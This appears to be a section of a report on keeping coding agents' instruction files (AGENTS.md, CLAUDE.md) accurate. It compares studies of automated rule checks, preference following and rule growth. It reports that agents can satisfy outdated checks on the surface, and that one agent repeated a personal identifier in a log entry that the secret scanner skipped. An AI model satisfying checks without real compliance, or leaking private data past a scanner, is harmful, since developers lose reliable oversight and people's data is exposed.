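In the test, GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. Their instruction files were generated for the experiment from contributor guides, linter settings and other project files. In two of the three conditions, the agent could correct its work over up to five rounds of feedback.

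| What the agent had | Final patches without a violation | Issues resolved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 185 s |
| File and criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 379 s |
| File and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 240 s |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% overstates the benefit, because the same checks guided the agent's corrections and scored its patches. The checks also made mistakes. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of 384 violations flagged in existing code to be correct. A separate model reviewed the final patches and found no fault in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the instruction file alone. By that measure, the checks made almost no difference, though the model may have mainly assessed other rules.

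Another reason to doubt the 50.3% is that the paper reports identical results for those patches from the checks and from the reviewing model. Both sets of results show 151 of 300 patches clean and an average of 1.01 violations, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

The increase in resolved issues over the file alone has a p-value of 0.031, but it would not be significant after a standard correction for Sharma's three comparisons. The safest conclusion is that agents can usually satisfy a check that explains what is wrong, and that doing so didn't reduce their overall success.

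Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent measurement in *TellOnce*. They built 19 tasks from real sessions in which users had corrected a coding agent. The tasks cover 29 hand-labelled preferences, such as removing temporary files. They then tested six models without stating the preferences in the tasks.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
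| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made no difference, while adding conditions and checks raised compliance by 16 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the clearer conditions.

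A check also keeps enforcing a rule after it goes stale. ContextCov interprets "Use pnpm" strictly and blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere. If the team has since adopted bun, the next agent to use it gets an error, and somebody may then correct the rule. Sharma sees this as an advantage over a file that goes stale unnoticed. But an agent can easily satisfy many outdated checks. If a check still required print(), the agent would write print() and get no error.

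### What six weeks of checks missed

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures while diligently adding checks on his own. Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, although two audits on one day found 35 of them. He fixed 23 failures with a written rule and 38 with code. For the other 57, he only corrected the affected document or record.

A new kind of stale statement kept appearing within days of each check, and the two audits on October 14 found 38 more stale statements. Of the 48 failures involving stale documentation, 13 were followed by another of the same kind. For the other 35, it was too early to tell or the records were unclear. "Same kind" is broad, so a check may have stopped every outdated count but not an outdated script name.

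The safeguards also caused problems. The hook that had blocked a harmless edit for quoting a dangerous Git command blocked another for the same reason weeks later. To keep his laptop's copy of the repository current, he added a timer that set local edits aside, downloaded changes and restored the edits. It ran 197 times, sometimes while an agent was working, which caused conflicts until he made the timer wait. One agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then repeated it in the log entry about the removal, which the scanner for secrets did not check.

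His limit on the size of AGENTS.md had a mixed result:

| Words | Start | Day 41 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 916 | 1,435 | +57% |
| Skills and nested rule files | 4,005 | 13,687 | +242% |
| All rule text | 4,921 | 15,122 | +207% |

The limit did keep down the text that agents load in every session, but the rules that moved elsewhere can go stale too. A team that limits one file should therefore also track the total:

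```
git ls-files -z '*AGENTS.md' '*CLAUDE.md' '*SKILL.md' \
  '.claude/rules/*' '.cursor/rules/*' | xargs -0 cat | wc -w
```

### Keeping several files in step

A team that uses several coding agents may need both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. If people maintain the two by hand, a correction to one can easily miss the other. The project ras-commander decided in April 2026 to keep all shared instructions in AGENTS.md, as ras-commander's *Multi-Harness Agent Contract* (2026) records. Its CLAUDE.md files only load the shared text and add notes for Claude. The simplest version looks like this:

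```
@AGENTS.md

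## Claude Code only
- Use the release skill when you publish a version.
```

Anthropic documents several ways to share text, and each can fail:

| Method | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Import with `@AGENTS.md` | Some other tools do not expand imports. Claude Code ignores an import inside backticks and cuts a path at an unescaped space. |
| Symbolic link, a file that points to another | On Windows, Git may create a one-line text file instead of the link. |
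| One-time copy, such as `/import` makes | The copy starts to diverge at the next edit. |
| A sentence that asks Claude to read AGENTS.md | Claude may not open the file. |
| A hook that prints AGENTS.md at the start | The agent gets the text twice if Claude Code also loads the file itself. |

Two colleagues with the same files may give their agents different instructions if those files import others from outside the working directory. Claude Code prompts each developer to approve these imports once per project. If a developer declines, it leaves the imports out of later sessions without prompting again.

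Generated copies work with every tool, but somebody may edit the copy instead of the source. A job that rebuilds the copy on each pull request can catch this:

```
cat AGENTS.md docs/claude-only.md > CLAUDE.md
git diff --exit-code CLAUDE.md
```

The second command returns an error if the committed copy differs from the new one. For a team with Claude Code and one other tool, the import is usually the better choice because there is no second copy to maintain. The team should run `/context all` to confirm that the file loads.

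Sarajčić objects to agents sharing one file at all, because agents with different jobs need different instructions. For example, a rule on how to build a feature can give a reviewing agent the builder's assumptions. This is a good reason to keep role-specific rules out of AGENTS.md, but planners, builders and reviewers all need to know where the handlers are.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

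#### Automatic memory

By default, Claude Code keeps notes for itself in local sessions. It saves corrections, the user's preferences, facts about ongoing work and places to find information, and is meant to skip anything it can learn from the code. Every session loads the start of the notes' index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB.

These notes stay on one machine, so no colleague reviews them. If two developers on the warehouse team correct Claude in opposite ways, their agents will follow different conventions, and the repository will not show why. When a user asks Claude to "remember" something, Claude also saves it in these notes unless asked to add it to CLAUDE.md. The monthly review is a good time to open the notes with `/memory`, move the useful corrections into the shared file and delete the rest.

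#### Rules from review comments

The Microsoft team adds a rule whenever an accepted review comment describes a mistake that could recur. Its file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in three weeks and gained none in the fourth. Of the 18 rules, 7 came from human reviewers and 4 from review bots. The other 7 came from production errors and the agents' own analysis, although the paper presents review as the only source of rules.

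None of the nine kinds of error the team tracked recurred. The researchers count 74 opportunities for recurrence by adding up the later sessions for each kind. But only four of the 11 sessions were spent writing code for a pull request, while others were reviews or incident investigations, so many of the 74 were probably not real opportunities.

Approval was apparently looser in practice than planned. Changes were supposed to go through pull requests, but the file had only two committed revisions alongside "continuous local growth".

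#### Checking a new rule against the old ones

A reviewer who sees only the changed lines can miss a conflict with an unchanged one. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches existing entries for conflicts when someone adds a new one. In one example, the user adds a rule to squash commits, which means merging them into one, before pushing a branch. The tool highlights "Keep commits focused on a single change" and leaves the decision to the user.

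On four small test sets, one made of Cursor rules, the tool's recall was 1.6 times that of a model given the whole list at once, but its precision was lower by the same factor. The researchers accepted the lower precision because early users considered a missed conflict far worse than a false alarm.

Twelve people then used the tool and ChatGPT's Canvas editor to update lists of 30 entries, either a game design or notes about a user's finances. Half of them always looked for conflicts before making any change with the new tool. Canvas found no conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without checking further. The models were older and the lists did not contain coding rules, but the result suggests that human approval offers little protection if the reviewer never sees the conflicting lines.

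#### Why unattended loops accumulate rules

An agent's mistake prompts an automatic system to add a rule, but nothing prompts the system to remove the rule when a new model stops making that mistake. Zhou and colleagues designed TellOnce to revise rules after new feedback, but it removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. Users have no reason to retract a rule that causes no visible trouble. The Microsoft team lists "monotonic growth" among its design principles, meaning that its system adds and refines rules but doesn't remove them.

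Existing tests are too short to show the consequences. TellOnce learned from simulated users in eight practice scenarios on one benchmark, and the researchers then froze its rules. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it broke 39.2% of the users' preferences in new scenarios, a large improvement on the best competing method's 81.5%. But the test could not show whether the rules would go stale, because they were frozen. The growth of the Microsoft team's rules leveled off after three weeks, perhaps because they already covered the most common mistakes, but four weeks is too short to tell.

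Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes looking for rules to remove at each model upgrade. The system would store the task that led to each rule and replay that task on the new model without the rule. For tasks as small as his, which cost 12 cents a run, replaying 59 times for each of 18 rules would cost about $127. The system could then propose deletions for a person to approve, but it would not propose deleting rules that guard against rare disasters.
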